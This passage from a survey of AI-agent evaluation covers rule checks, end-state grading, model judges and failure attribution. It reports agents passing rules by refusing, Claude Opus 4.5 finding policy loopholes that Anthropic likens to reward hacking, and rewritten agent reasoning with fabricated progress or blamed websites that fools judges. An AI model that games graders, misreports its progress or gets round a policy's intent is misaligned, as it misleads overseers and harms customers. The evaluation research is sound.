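| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.6% | 0.596 | 11.9% | 0.867 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 50.8% | 0.789 | 29.2% | 0.961 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 43.3% | 0.874 | 68.6% | 0.829 |
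| Gemma-4-26B | 32.5% | 0.617 | 11.1% | 0.717 |

Correct answers and compliance measure different things. DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually reached the right number but rarely made its calls in the prescribed order, while Qwen3-Next-80B followed the procedure fairly well but got most answers wrong. The low scores for order need some caution because the program generated its rules from one correct trace per task, which makes them somewhat rigid, like a reference trajectory. The tools always returned the same output for the same input, so a model could break a rule without affecting the answer by making independent calls in another order or several at once. The prompts did set out the procedure, so these were failures to follow instructions, but they are much less serious than refunding a fare before checking the rules.

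Block-and-warn raised compliance for five of the seven models and slightly lowered it for two that had started high. In the third setting, the software ended the run after repeated violations. Six of the seven models complied less in this setting than under block-and-warn, because an agent can't correct a violation once its run has ended. For an airline, ending a run after the cancellation but before the refund could be worse than the original violation.

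The compliance score also worked as a training signal. Qwen3-4B, a small model, went from 13.4% to 57.2% correct answers on the full benchmark after training on a reward that gave the score half the weight. Its average number of tool calls per run fell from about 50 to 9.

A second experiment shows how an agent can satisfy a rule by doing less. Elkoussy and Perez asked three models where particular functions and classes were defined in 16 public software projects, and gave them tools for reading the files. The rule was that every name, file path and number in the answer must appear in some tool result. Under the ordinary prompt, Qwen3.5-397B answered correctly in 49.7% of its runs, but none of those answers satisfied the rule, apparently because the model was answering from memory. More runs satisfied the rule under a stricter prompt that told models to answer from the files or refuse. For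 the two larger models, most of the increase came from refusals, which pass automatically because they contain no names to check. The conditional refund rule has the same loophole, since an agent that never cancels anything can't break it.

Elkoussy and Perez also compared this rule with a model judge that read the same traces. The two agreed on 77.6% of them, but both rejected most answers, and two graders with those rejection rates would have agreed on about 75% by chance.

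### Comparing the final database

An end-state check tests what the agent changed, regardless of the steps it took. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) made this method popular. It is the source of Cao and colleagues' corrupt successes and contains 115 customer-service tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The shop and the airline each have a database, tools for reading and changing it, and a written policy. A language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see.

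Grading works as follows:

1. The task's author writes down the calls that should change the database, with their arguments. These calls determine the expected final database.
2. The agent talks to the simulated customer and uses the tools until the conversation ends.
3. The grader compares the agent's final database with the expected one. Any difference gives a score of 0.
4. Some tasks also require the agent to tell the customer certain facts. The grader searches the agent's messages for the exact text.
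5. The trial passes only if it meets both conditions.

In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but can do only one of these and wants to know how much money each would save. The agent passes if its only change to the database is to return the bottle, with the refund going to the right credit card, and its messages contain "54.04" and "41.64". It may look up any information it needs. The text search is crude, since "you will not get 54.04 back" would also match the first number.

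This design requires a particular result rather than a particular path, so the run with the combined lookup tool passes. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) describes this as accepting any trajectory that leads to the target state. It notes that a single check at the end overlooks efficiency and conversation quality, but uses one for simplicity and consistency with how others report τ-bench results.

The original refund run also passes, because reading the policy doesn't change the database and the grader doesn't check whether the agent read it. If the customer had bought the ticket two days earlier, the expected database would contain no refund, and the same four calls would fail.

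The agent's score therefore depends on which customers the test includes. An agent that never checks the policy and refunds everyone in full scores 80% if 80 of 100 customers are owed a full refund, and 100% if all of them are. Anthropic recommends testing both cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it should not, which it learned while trying to make Claude search the web when necessary but not for everything. For the airline, this means including many customers who ask for refunds they are not due. An end-state check can then expose the missing policy lookup through the wrong refunds it causes.

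Yao and colleagues acknowledged the gap from the start, describing a pass as perhaps "necessary but not sufficient" for success, because an agent might issue a return without the confirmation that the policy requires. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that checks traces against the rules an agent received. Of 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a perfect score on tau2-bench, 48 (83%) contained at least one breach of procedure. That figure probably overstates the danger, because one frequent violation was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which the rules forbid but which need not harm anybody. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also several generations old.

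In τ-bench, the agent receives the policy as text at the start. A rule like the one about `check_policy` would not work there, because the trace has no tool call for reading the policy. The airline can check this step only because its agent has to call a tool to read the policy.

### The airline test that Claude Opus 4.5 failed

An end-state check assumes the task's author has found every acceptable end state. Yao and colleagues tried to allow only one per task. They wrote each customer's instructions, ran an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo, read the traces and revised the wording until they were sure no ambiguity remained. They ran each shop task more than 40 times. This procedure finds the alternatives GPT-4 Turbo was likely to try, but a stronger model may find others.

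That happened with Claude Opus 4.5 on the airline tasks in tau2-bench. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes a distressed customer with a basic economy ticket who wants to move a flight by two days. The airline doesn't allow flight changes on those tickets, so the expected response in the benchmark is a refusal. But the policy also lets passengers change cabin, even from basic economy, and lets passengers in other cabins change their flights. The model therefore proposed upgrading the customer first and then changing the flights. This would cost the customer more, but each step was within the written rules. The grader marked the trial as a failure.

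In its announcement, Anthropic calls the solution "insightful (and legitimate)", but concedes that in other settings, finding clever ways around a constraint could count as reward hacking, in which a model games its objective. Anthropic is more critical in the system card, a technical report published with the model, where it describes a path to "an outcome the policy was designed to prevent" and a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions. It also reports a second loophole, in which the model cancelled a basic economy booking and made a new one with the desired dates. The model stopped using these loopholes when Anthropic stated explicitly that the policy was meant to prevent changes by any route.

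The system card is more persuasive about what the airline wanted, while the announcement better reflects the wording of its policy. A customer would probably prefer the upgrade to a refusal. An airline that sells cheap tickets on the condition that passengers can't change them might not, although it would collect the price of the upgrade. The benchmark's policy doesn't settle the question, and the grader has no way to settle it. Even cancelling and rebooking isn't clearly wrong, since Yao and colleagues illustrate the original τ-bench with an agent that refuses to change a basic economy flight and is then supposed to propose cancelling and rebooking.

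A written rule would not avoid the problem. "Never change the flights on a ticket that is in basic economy" allows the upgrade trick, because the ticket is in another cabin by the time the flights change, while "Never change the flights on a ticket that was sold as basic economy" forbids it. Someone at the airline has to choose between these rules before any code can check the trace.

The effect on scores was large. Anthropic made a corrected version of the airline tasks, which dealt with the loopholes and with other errors in the tasks and grading:

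| Model | Airline tasks as written | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0% | 77.9% |

Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 score equally well on the original tasks. After the corrections they are ten points apart, and Sonnet 4.5 has lost its seven-point lead over Opus 4.1. The loopholes account for only part of these changes. Anthropic was also correcting a test of its own models, though it submitted the fixes to the benchmark's maintainers. Anthropic advises against using the original airline tasks to compare models or to measure how well they follow policy.

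### Detectors for suspicious patterns

Some fixed checks look for general signs of trouble, such as an unusually large number of tool calls, and need neither a reference nor a task-specific rule. In *Parsing the Stream*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) tested a set of such detectors on 30 synthetic traces containing 48 planted faults. The detectors found all 48 and raised no false alarms on the clean traces, so precision and recall were both 1.0.

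Catching all 48 planted faults shows that the code works as intended, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp claim no more than that. The researchers decided what a fault looks like and then planted examples, so the 48 are not a random sample of the faults that occur in practice. If they were, a perfect result would suggest a miss rate below about 6%.

On real work, the detector for too many tool calls also flagged runs that legitimately needed many. An airline that set a limit of, say, ten calls would have the same problem. The limit would not flag the refund run, which has four calls, but it would flag an agent that correctly rebooked a party of twelve one passenger at a time. A higher limit would avoid that false alarm but miss an agent stuck in a short loop. Such a detector is useful for choosing traces for someone to read, but it is a poor basis for failing a trial.

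Even a simple count can be wrong. In the logs that Pakhomov and Nijkamp analysed, the software split each model message into several records and repeated the message's token count on every one. Adding up the records overstated one session's input tokens by a factor of 3.49. A program would make the same mistake every time, so a fixed check can be consistent without being correct.

### Using a rule and an end-state check together

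Since rules and end-state checks miss different things, the airline might require a run to pass both. The following table applies the conditional policy rule and the database comparison to five versions of the refund:

| Run | Acceptable? | Policy rule | Final database |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy check; refund due | no | fails | passes |
| No policy check; refund paid but not due | no | fails | fails |
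| Policy checked and ignored; refund paid but not due | no | passes | fails |
| Agent does nothing; refund due | no | passes | fails |
| Combined lookup tool; refund due | yes | fails | passes |

Requiring a run to pass both checks rejects all four bad runs, including two that the rule alone would accept, but it also rejects the good one. Each check gives the first and last runs the same verdict, although one agent ignored the policy and the other read it, so no weighting of the two scores can separate them. The airline has to amend the rule to accept either `check_policy` or `get_booking_with_rules`, and it will know to do this only if somebody reads the good run's trace.

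Some benchmarks build the combination into their tasks. According to *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), ToolSandbox, which has 1,032 scenarios, grades milestones during the run as well as at the end, and specifies events that must not happen. For the refund, a milestone could be that the agent has obtained the fare rules by any means, and a forbidden event could be a second refund. This gives an agent more freedom than a full reference trajectory, but whoever writes the task has more to specify. *When Interfaces Speak* introduces its own benchmark of 1,000 tasks in ten domains, graded by an exact match of the final database.

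A fixed check gives unusually firm evidence when the rule is right and the trace is complete. In the refund run, the trace shows that the agent cancelled the booking without calling `check_policy`. That finding needs no further review if the trace contains every tool call, but it is false if the instrumentation missed the call or stored it under another name. A database that matches the expected end state is equally firm evidence that one trial ended correctly. It doesn't show how often the agent would succeed, or whether it would refuse a customer who was owed nothing.

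On live traffic, the airline can apply its rules but can rarely use the database comparison, because nobody has worked out the right end state in advance.

Neither check covers most of what the agent tells the customer. Cao and colleagues point out that a check on tools, order and arguments can't establish whether the agent described the policy accurately. In Mistral-Large-3, one of the three models they tested, false statements about policy or data made up most of the violations they found. The airline needs a person or a model judge to catch such statements.

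## Experiments on language models as judges of trajectories

A model judge can look for false statements to customers, which fixed checks miss, usually for less than a dollar per trace. It also makes mistakes, and its error rate depends heavily on the material it is given and the instructions in its prompt.

### How a model judge works

A model judge receives the trace as part of its prompt. *Gaming the Judge* (2026), a study of judges for web-browsing agents, uses a typical prompt, which contains the user's task, the agent's actions, the reasoning the agent wrote before each action, and screenshots of the pages it visited. The judge writes its own reasoning and then gives a verdict of "success" or "failure".

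A rubric makes the verdict more specific. For the refund, it might have three criteria:

1. The agent read the refund rules before it cancelled the booking.
2. The refund was the amount that the rules allow.
3. Every statement to the customer agrees with a tool result.

The judge answers yes or no to each criterion and gives a reason. It can't check the second one unless the developers put the refund rules in its prompt, because the agent never looked them up and they don't appear in the trace.

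Rubrics help some judges more than others. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on lists of tool calls for which a program had computed the correct grades. One judge came 4.8 to 6.5 percentage points closer to those grades when it scored each criterion separately instead of answering in free form. A second judge, grading a different agent, improved less, and did slightly worse with the rubric on the hardest tasks.

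Developers also have to decide how much of the trace to show the judge. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared several judge designs for web agents. One showed the judge the agent's reasoning and actions plus the final page, while another showed it a model-written summary of how the pages had changed. This choice limits what the judge can catch. A judge that sees only the last page of the airline's website can't tell whether the agent opened the refund rules.

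Since judges can vary from run to run, Kirgis and colleagues recommend storing the judge's input, rubric and decision with the trace. Otherwise nobody can later tell whether a change in scores came from the agent or the judge.

### Comparing judges with people

To validate a judge, researchers have people label a sample of traces and compare the labels with the judge's verdicts. Suppose airline staff label 100 refund runs, 60 as successes and 40 as failures, and a judge passes 54 of the successes and 10 of the failures. These measures describe its errors:

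- Recall is the share of real successes that it passes: 54 of 60, or 90%.
- The false positive rate is the share of real failures that it passes: 10 of 40, or 25%.
- Precision is the share of its passes that are real successes: 54 of 64, or 84%.

Precision depends on the mix of runs as well as on the judge. On a harder test with 20 successes and 80 failures, the same judge would pass 18 successes and 20 failures, and its precision would drop to 47%. Some studies ask judges to find faults instead of successes. In those studies, the equivalent error is a false alarm, in which the judge flags a sound run.

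AgentRewardBench was an early large test of this kind. Six experts labelled 1,302 traces from web agents, and Lù and colleagues ran 12 judges on them. GPT-4o had the highest precision of the judges, 69.8%, so about three in ten of the runs it passed were failures. Its recall was 83.1%. The fixed checks that came with the web tasks had a higher precision, 83.8%, but passed only 55.9% of the successful runs. Human labels are imperfect too, as two experts who labelled the same runs agreed on success 89.3% of the time.

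Later models do better, although they differ in how lenient they are. *Gaming the Judge* combined 300 of these traces with 500 new ones and tested nine judges, including these:

| Judge | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 84.1% | 7.8% | 93.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.1% | 15.6% | 86.9% |
| GPT-4o | 91.6% | 29.2% | 79.3% |
| Pixtral-12B | 90.7% | 41.9% | 72.6% |

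GPT-4o has better recall on successes than GPT-5-mini but passes almost four times as many of the failures. An airline that cares more about avoiding wrong refunds than avoiding extra reviews should prefer GPT-5-mini.

*iPrefBench* (2026), which tests whether phone agents respect a user's preferences, reports the best agreement between a model judge and human annotators in recent work. Its judge matched the annotators on 95.7% of rubric criteria across 100 traces. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.89. However, each trace had only one annotator, so the comparison doesn't show how often two people would have disagreed. A second judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, gave the same answer as the first on 95.9% of criteria, so the results are unlikely to depend on the choice of judge, although two models can make the same mistake.

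*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), which has 931 human-labelled traces, finds that a judge that gets 10–15% of them wrong can substantially change the ranking of agents. Such errors could therefore affect which agent a developer chooses.

### Questions that judges answer badly

High overall agreement between judges and human annotators can hide large differences between questions. In *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents operate desktop software to carry out 305 tasks, which are divided into 2,814 subgoals that must be completed in order. Human annotators labelled every step in the agents' traces, recording which subgoal it was aimed at, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step made progress on it or completed it. Judges from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family then answered the same questions.

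The scores below are macro-F1. F1 combines precision and recall into one number. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" answers, so a rare answer counts as much as a common one. The human scores come from a second person who labelled the traces independently.

| Question about the step | Second person | GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is it aimed at? | 98.4 | 97.0 |
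| Is the subgoal feasible? | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Does the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The judge is nearly as good as a person at recognising completed work but far worse at recognising an impossible request. People labelled 15.3% of cases infeasible, while the judge did so in 9.7% of cases without explicit reasoning and only 5.1% with maximum reasoning. Wang and colleagues suspect that feasibility and progress are more subjective than completion, since a missing menu option may be in a submenu that nobody has opened yet. Subjectivity can explain only part of the gap, because the two human labellers agreed with each other much more than the judge agreed with them.

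This weakness would matter to the airline. If a customer asks for a refund that the rules exclude, the agent should refuse, but a judge that overestimates what is possible may treat that correct refusal as a failure.

Language model judges have a related difficulty with long traces. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared judgments by Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 with the majority view of three annotators on 200 runs by coding agents. The models agreed well with the annotators on local details, such as which files an agent had read. They struggled to judge whether the agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking all its actions and their combined effect.

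*Beyond Final Answers* (2026) found a similar split in industrial workflows that involve several agents. The judge agreed with people in 176 of 224 cases (78.6%) on whether a trace contained any hallucination, meaning an invented or unsupported claim. When both found one, they often disagreed about its type, and the judge identified only 4 of the 19 hallucinations that people classed as logical errors. A developer who knew only the overall agreement rate might rely on the judge for logical errors, which it tends to miss.

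### Judging a trace with one call

At maximum reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol cost about 82 cents per trace in OSWorld-Pro. Luna, the smallest model in the family, cost about 5 cents, and its average score over the four questions was 75.7, against 82.0 for Sol. Both are cheap compared with the annotators, who needed between 5 and 20 hours per task. But an airline with 10,000 conversations a day would spend over $8,000 daily to judge them all with Sol.

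Some diagnostic systems cost more because they call a model several times per trace, typically to assess individual steps before the whole run. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes LiteTrajEval, which makes one call per trace. Ordinary software first shortens the trace to at most 50,000 characters. It compresses long tool results, replaces repeated text with a short reference, and cuts most heavily in steps its rules have not marked as warnings or errors. The judge model then scores the run against a rubric and lists suspect steps.

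Phan and colleagues compared LiteTrajEval with AgentRx, a system that makes several calls, on 73 failed runs. Both systems used GPT-5-mini. LiteTrajEval cost $0.42 in total, compared with $2.46 for AgentRx, and was more than eight times faster. It reported a fault in 69 runs, compared with 68 for AgentRx, and the steps it flagged were closer to those that people had marked.

All 73 runs had failed, though, so the experiment doesn't measure false alarms, and a judge that flagged every run would have scored 73 out of 73. Shortening the traces could also remove evidence the judge needs. When an agent refunds the wrong amount, every tool may return normally, so the rules mark nothing. In a long trace, the software could then cut the original ticket price from an early lookup and leave the judge with nothing to compare the refund with.

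### Planted faults at a refund desk

Researchers can test a judge without paying people to label traces by introducing faults into correct traces and checking whether the judge detects them. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) does this for a simulated support desk very like the invented airline. A scripted agent always follows the procedure: it verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the policy, checks eligibility, then refunds or escalates, and replies. Software changes one thing in a copy of a correct run and replays it, so every faulty run has a matching clean run. The test set had 100 clean runs and 50 runs with each of six faults.

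The main judge was Qwen2.5 14B, a small open model. The table covers four faults that did not affect the agent's reply to the customer. The judge received every step in both columns, and only its instructions differed.

| Planted fault | Flagged when told to check each step | Flagged when told to judge the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | 50 of 50 | 6 of 50 |
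| Requests the policy for an invented product code | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Refunds the wrong amount | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

The first fault is almost exactly what the airline's agent did. The judge had the evidence each time but rarely reported the fault unless it was instructed to check the steps. With those instructions, it also raised no false alarms on the 100 clean runs.

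Mohammadi also tested a version that saw only the customer's request and the final reply. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with each of these four faults, but it flagged their clean twins just as often because the replies were identical, so it had not detected any of the faults. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one. A claim that a judge "catches 99% of faults" is therefore uninformative without its false alarm rate.

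The judge did worst at detecting invented claims, the task for which the airline most needs a judge. In 50 runs, the software added an invented sentence to an otherwise correct reply, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere in the trace. The judge that checked each step flagged 9 of these runs. Eight of the 9 contained the same sentence about a voucher, and the judge caught only 1 of the other 42. In one case, it went through all six steps, concluded that the agent had followed the procedure and reported no error with 92% confidence. The test used only four different invented sentences and a small model as the judge, so a stronger judge might do much better. The airline should test a stronger judge before relying on it.

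### Rewriting the agent's reasoning

An agent's own account of its work can mislead a judge. *Gaming the Judge* measured this effect by having Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite the agents' stated reasoning in web traces while keeping the actions and screenshots unchanged. Rewriting the reasoning can't turn a failed run into a success, so a judge that changes its verdict from failure to success was influenced by the rewritten reasoning.

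In one run, the task was to find a hotel package starting on March 30, but the agent clicked March 31. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, correctly failed the run. After the agent's reasoning was rewritten to say that it had selected March 30, the judge passed the run, even though the trace still showed the click on March 31.

The effect depended on the type of rewrite:

| Rewrite | What it adds | Rise in false positive rate |
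|---|---|---|
| Reflective reasoning | a slow, careful tone | comparatively small |
| Competence boosting | a confident tone | about 5–10 points |
| Environment blaming | invented problems with the website | 7.5 points for o4-mini, 7.8 for Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Progress fabrication | steps that never happened | 20–30 points for GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V |

A fifth rewrite redefined the task to suit what the agent had done. False content consistently misled the judges more than a change of tone did. The paper's headline figure, a rise of up to 90%, is relative. For GPT-4o, fabricated progress raised the false positive rate by 27 percentage points, from 29% to about 56%.

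The effect also appeared in live agents. Two versions of an agent built on GPT-5-mini attempted 50 web tasks, one instructed to report problems plainly and the other to sound confident and play problems down. They succeeded about equally often, but two judges overstated the confident agent's success rate by 19.6 and 22.9 percentage points. An airline that trained its agent on such a judge's scores could make the agent sound more confident without improving its performance.

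Telling the judge in the prompt to rely on actions and screenshots and not to trust the agent's reasoning blindly reduced the rise caused by fabricated progress from 27 to 18 points for GPT-4o and from 7.5 to 3 for o4-mini, but only from 36 to 32 for Pixtral-12B. A rubric of key points also helped some judges, but less consistently. Taking a majority vote over 32 verdicts instead of 4 required eight times the computation but reduced the relative rise for GPT-4o only from about 93% to 84%.

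These defences also made judges reject more genuine successes. In some cases, recall fell by 10 to 20 points when judges were given strong warnings or when all of the agent's reasoning was removed, since that reasoning often helps a judge understand what a click was for. The drop in recall supports the paper's conclusion that the defences mostly make judges stricter without making them better at telling real progress from invented progress.

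GPT-5 supplied the success labels for the 500 new traces, after matching one person's labels perfectly on a sample of 50. That match is weaker evidence of GPT-5's accuracy than it sounds, because the scores reported for two other models on the sample are possible only if it contained two or four cases of the outcome being counted. All nine judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to current models.

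### When failures are rare

In most of these experiments, a large share of the runs had failed. An agent that already serves customers may fail much less often, and this changes what a flag means. Suppose 1% of the airline's runs fail and a judge is right 90% of the time on both failed and sound runs. Out of 10,000 runs:

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
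| Sound runs | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

The judge flags 10.8% of the runs, but only 90 of its 1,080 flags, about 8%, are real failures. A manager who took 10.8% as the agent's failure rate would overestimate it by a factor of almost eleven.

The flags are still useful for deciding what to read. Staff who read all 1,080 flagged runs would find 90 failures, compared with about 11 in the same number of runs chosen at random. Kirgis and colleagues argue that a search for rare disasters, such as a deleted database, should accept some false alarms to miss as few incidents as possible, because a few confirmed incidents may be all the evaluator needs and people can check each flag by hand. This works only if there are few enough flags to check.

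Real judges show the same pattern. AgentRewardBench also assessed whether agents had taken unnecessary actions that could cause side effects, such as buying products nobody requested. In one configuration, GPT-4o mini flagged 70.8% of the runs with such actions, but only 7.2% of its flags were correct. Mohammadi's judge raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but a sample that small is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6%. If the rate were 3.6% and 5% of live runs were faulty, only about 55% of the judge's flags would be correct.

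### Correcting the failure rate

If the airline knows how often its judge errs, it can work back from the share of flagged runs to the real failure rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the method, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Three quantities go into it:

- *p* is the share of runs that the judge flags.
- *s*, the sensitivity, is the share of failed runs that it flags.
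- *c*, the specificity, is the share of sound runs that it passes.

If the true failure rate is *θ*, the flags consist of correct ones from failed runs and false alarms from sound runs:

*p* = *sθ* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *θ*)

Solving for *θ* gives:

*θ* = (*p* − (1 − *c*)) / (*s* + *c* − 1)

With the airline's numbers, this is (0.108 − 0.10) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.008 / 0.8 = 0.01, the correct 1%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the two error rates from human-labelled examples and reporting the corrected figure with a confidence interval.

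The correction is fragile when failures are rare, because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. Suppose the agent's true failure rate is 1%, and the judge's false alarm rate is 12% on live traffic instead of the 10% that staff measured in testing. The judge then flags 12.78% of the runs, and the formula gives a failure rate of about 3.5%. If the false alarm rate on live traffic is 8%, the formula gives about −1.5%, which is impossible.

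Chance alone can cause an error of this size. If staff measure the specificity on 200 sound runs, its 95% margin is about four points either way, and the formula converts that to about five points on the failure rate. Reducing the margin on the failure rate to half a point would take roughly 21,000 labelled runs. The airline could get the same half-point margin without a judge by having people label about 1,500 randomly chosen live runs and counting the failures.

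A judge's error rates can shift for reasons the airline would not notice. Two months later, Mohammadi reran the judge that saw only the reply, using the same model and prompt but a newer version of the software that runs the model. Its false alarms on the same 100 clean runs fell from 33 to 23. Error rates can also shift because real faults differ from planted ones. The judge that checked each step caught 44 of 50 planted cases in which the agent stopped too early. Mohammadi then had Qwen2.5 14B run the desk for 60 conversations. Fixed checks found 13 faulty runs, all of them early stops, and the judge flagged only 6 of these. It also flagged 4 of the other 47 runs, each of which contained a repeated call like the airline agent's harmless second lookup. The judge's total of 10 flags was close to the true 13 only because the 4 false alarms partly offset the 7 misses.

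Comparing two agents is riskier still, because the judge may be more accurate on one than on the other. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studied judges that graded two models' answers to exam questions. The denominator of the formula, *s* + *c* − 1, measures the judge's quality, and a small value magnifies any error in the measured rates. When Gemma 4 31B judged answers to biology questions, the denominator was about 0.53 for one model and about 0.18 for the other. Developers who measure the judge's errors once and use the result for both models can rank the worse model higher. One corrected comparison on the biology questions did so with high confidence.

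Fiedler proposes labeling some answers from each model and comparing the judge's error rates before trusting any correction. Another method was steadier in simulations. It starts with an estimate from human labels for the model in question and uses the judge's verdicts only to refine it. The airline would therefore have to collect new labels whenever it changes the agent substantially, which removes part of the saving from using a judge.

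### Using one model to judge another

If the airline doesn't trust a language model to handle refunds unsupervised, it may also doubt a second model that checks the first, or a third that checks the second. Verma and colleagues graded the judges in their experiment with a program, because using another model would have raised the same question "one level up", namely whether the judge can be trusted. They had a person check the program on 120 hard cases, and the two agreed on 92.7% of the grades. Most disagreements were over arguments to tool calls, where the program marked down harmless extras that the person accepted.

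The usual reply to the objection is that judging can be easier than acting. During a conversation, the agent has to remember to look up the refund rules. The judge has the finished trace and a rubric that mentions the rules, so it only has to check whether the lookup is there. Mohammadi's results support this for skipped steps. Qwen2.5 14B made mistakes in at least 13 of 60 conversations when it was the agent, but as a judge it found every planted case of a missing eligibility check.

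The advantage shrinks when judging requires the same knowledge as the task. Recognising an impossible subgoal in OSWorld-Pro, for example, requires knowledge of what the software can do, which the agent also needed. AgentJudgeBench shows this more directly. Without a reference answer, a judge has to work out the right tool calls from the request and the tool descriptions, which amounts to doing the task. On hard requests, six judges ranging from a 20-billion-parameter open model to GPT-5.4 scored almost the same. Their agreement with the program on Qwen3-32B's calls was between 81.1% and 81.7%, on a scale where an uninformative judge would score about 50%.

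The judge may also miss the same errors as the agent. The 7 early stops that Qwen2.5 14B missed all ended with a message that read as though the agent had resolved the case, and Qwen2.5 14B had written those messages itself. Adding judges doesn't help much if they make the same mistakes. On the hard requests in AgentJudgeBench, a panel of all six scored 79.5%, slightly below the best single judge. Mohammadi tried a majority vote over three verdicts from one model, which tripled the cost without a measurable gain.

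The reply to the regress objection is therefore strongest for questions like "did the agent check the policy?", which the airline can already answer with a line of code. The airline has no such code for detecting false statements to customers, so staff would have to label enough real conversations to learn how many the judge misses.

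## Experiments on finding the step that caused a failure

A correct verdict that a run failed doesn't show the developer what to change. In the version of the refund case where the customer bought the ticket two days earlier, no refund was due, and a good agent would have explained this and left the booking alone. The refund at step 4 is the most obvious error, but the agent had already gone wrong at step 3, when it cancelled the booking without reading the rules. In a run of 100 steps, a mistake may not become visible until dozens of steps later.

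Agents also recover from some of their mistakes. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) marked every mistake in 44 failed runs of Magentic-One, a team of agents for web and file tasks. It found 295 mistakes, and 68% of the runs contained at least two. Someone who blames the failure on the first mistake may pick one that the agents later corrected.

The order of calls in a trace does little to show which calls depend on each other. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026) point out in *AGENTTRAILS* that a call may use a result from many steps earlier, while neighbouring calls may be unrelated. In the refund run, both lookups returned the price of $240, and the trace doesn't show which one the model relied on when it issued the refund. AgentTrails tries to rebuild such links by connecting two calls when the later one repeats an exact identifier, such as a filename, from the earlier one's result.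 It keeps looser matches, such as a shared search term, as candidates for a language model to check. Wu and colleagues have hand-labelled only ten traces, containing 234 links, to test it.

*From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* (2026) uses links of this kind to work backward from a failure and discard steps that came before it but didn't contribute to it. *CodeTracer* (2026) arranges a coding agent's steps in a tree, with a new branch whenever a step changes the state of the work. These structures shorten the search, but they contain only steps that happened, so they would not include the missing policy check that made the refund run go wrong.

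### What counts as the cause

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a mistake in a failed run as a "decisive error" if replacing it with a correct action would have made the run succeed. The steps before the mistake stay the same, and the later steps follow from the correction. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest is treated as the cause of the failure.

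Barke and colleagues look instead for the first mistake from which the agent never recovers. In the refund run, this is the cancellation at step 3. That step is also the decisive error, unless the repeated lookup at step 2 counts as a mistake. In that case, the lookup is the decisive error, because replacing it with `check_policy` would also have prevented the failure.

Both definitions depend on what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. But in both projects, people chose the labels by reading traces, without rerunning anything.

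### Asking a model to read the trace

The simplest method is to give a model the failed trace and ask which step caused the failure. Zhang and colleagues tested this on their dataset, Who&When, which has 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. One of the systems is Magentic-One, and an algorithm generated the others, whose runs have at most ten steps. The tasks are questions that require research or other tool use. Three experts spent 84 hours finding the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run.

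GPT-4o read the traces in three ways: all at once, one step at a time until it saw a mistake, or by repeatedly choosing the half that contained the mistake. These are its scores when it did not have the correct answer to the original question:

| Way of reading | Agent, generated systems | Step, generated systems | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
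| Step by step | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Halving | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |

GPT-4o often identified the agent responsible for a failure but rarely the step. On the short runs, random guessing found the step more often than any of the three methods. When GPT-4o was given a whole Magentic-One trace at once, its answer was within five steps of the labeled step 43% of the time. On the longest traces, which had 93 to 130 steps, accuracy at finding the exact step fell almost to zero.

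The prompt was part of the problem. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) numbered the steps and added a short version of the annotators' instructions. When GPT-4o was given these changes and the correct answer to the question, its step accuracy on the Magentic-One runs rose from 6% to 24%.

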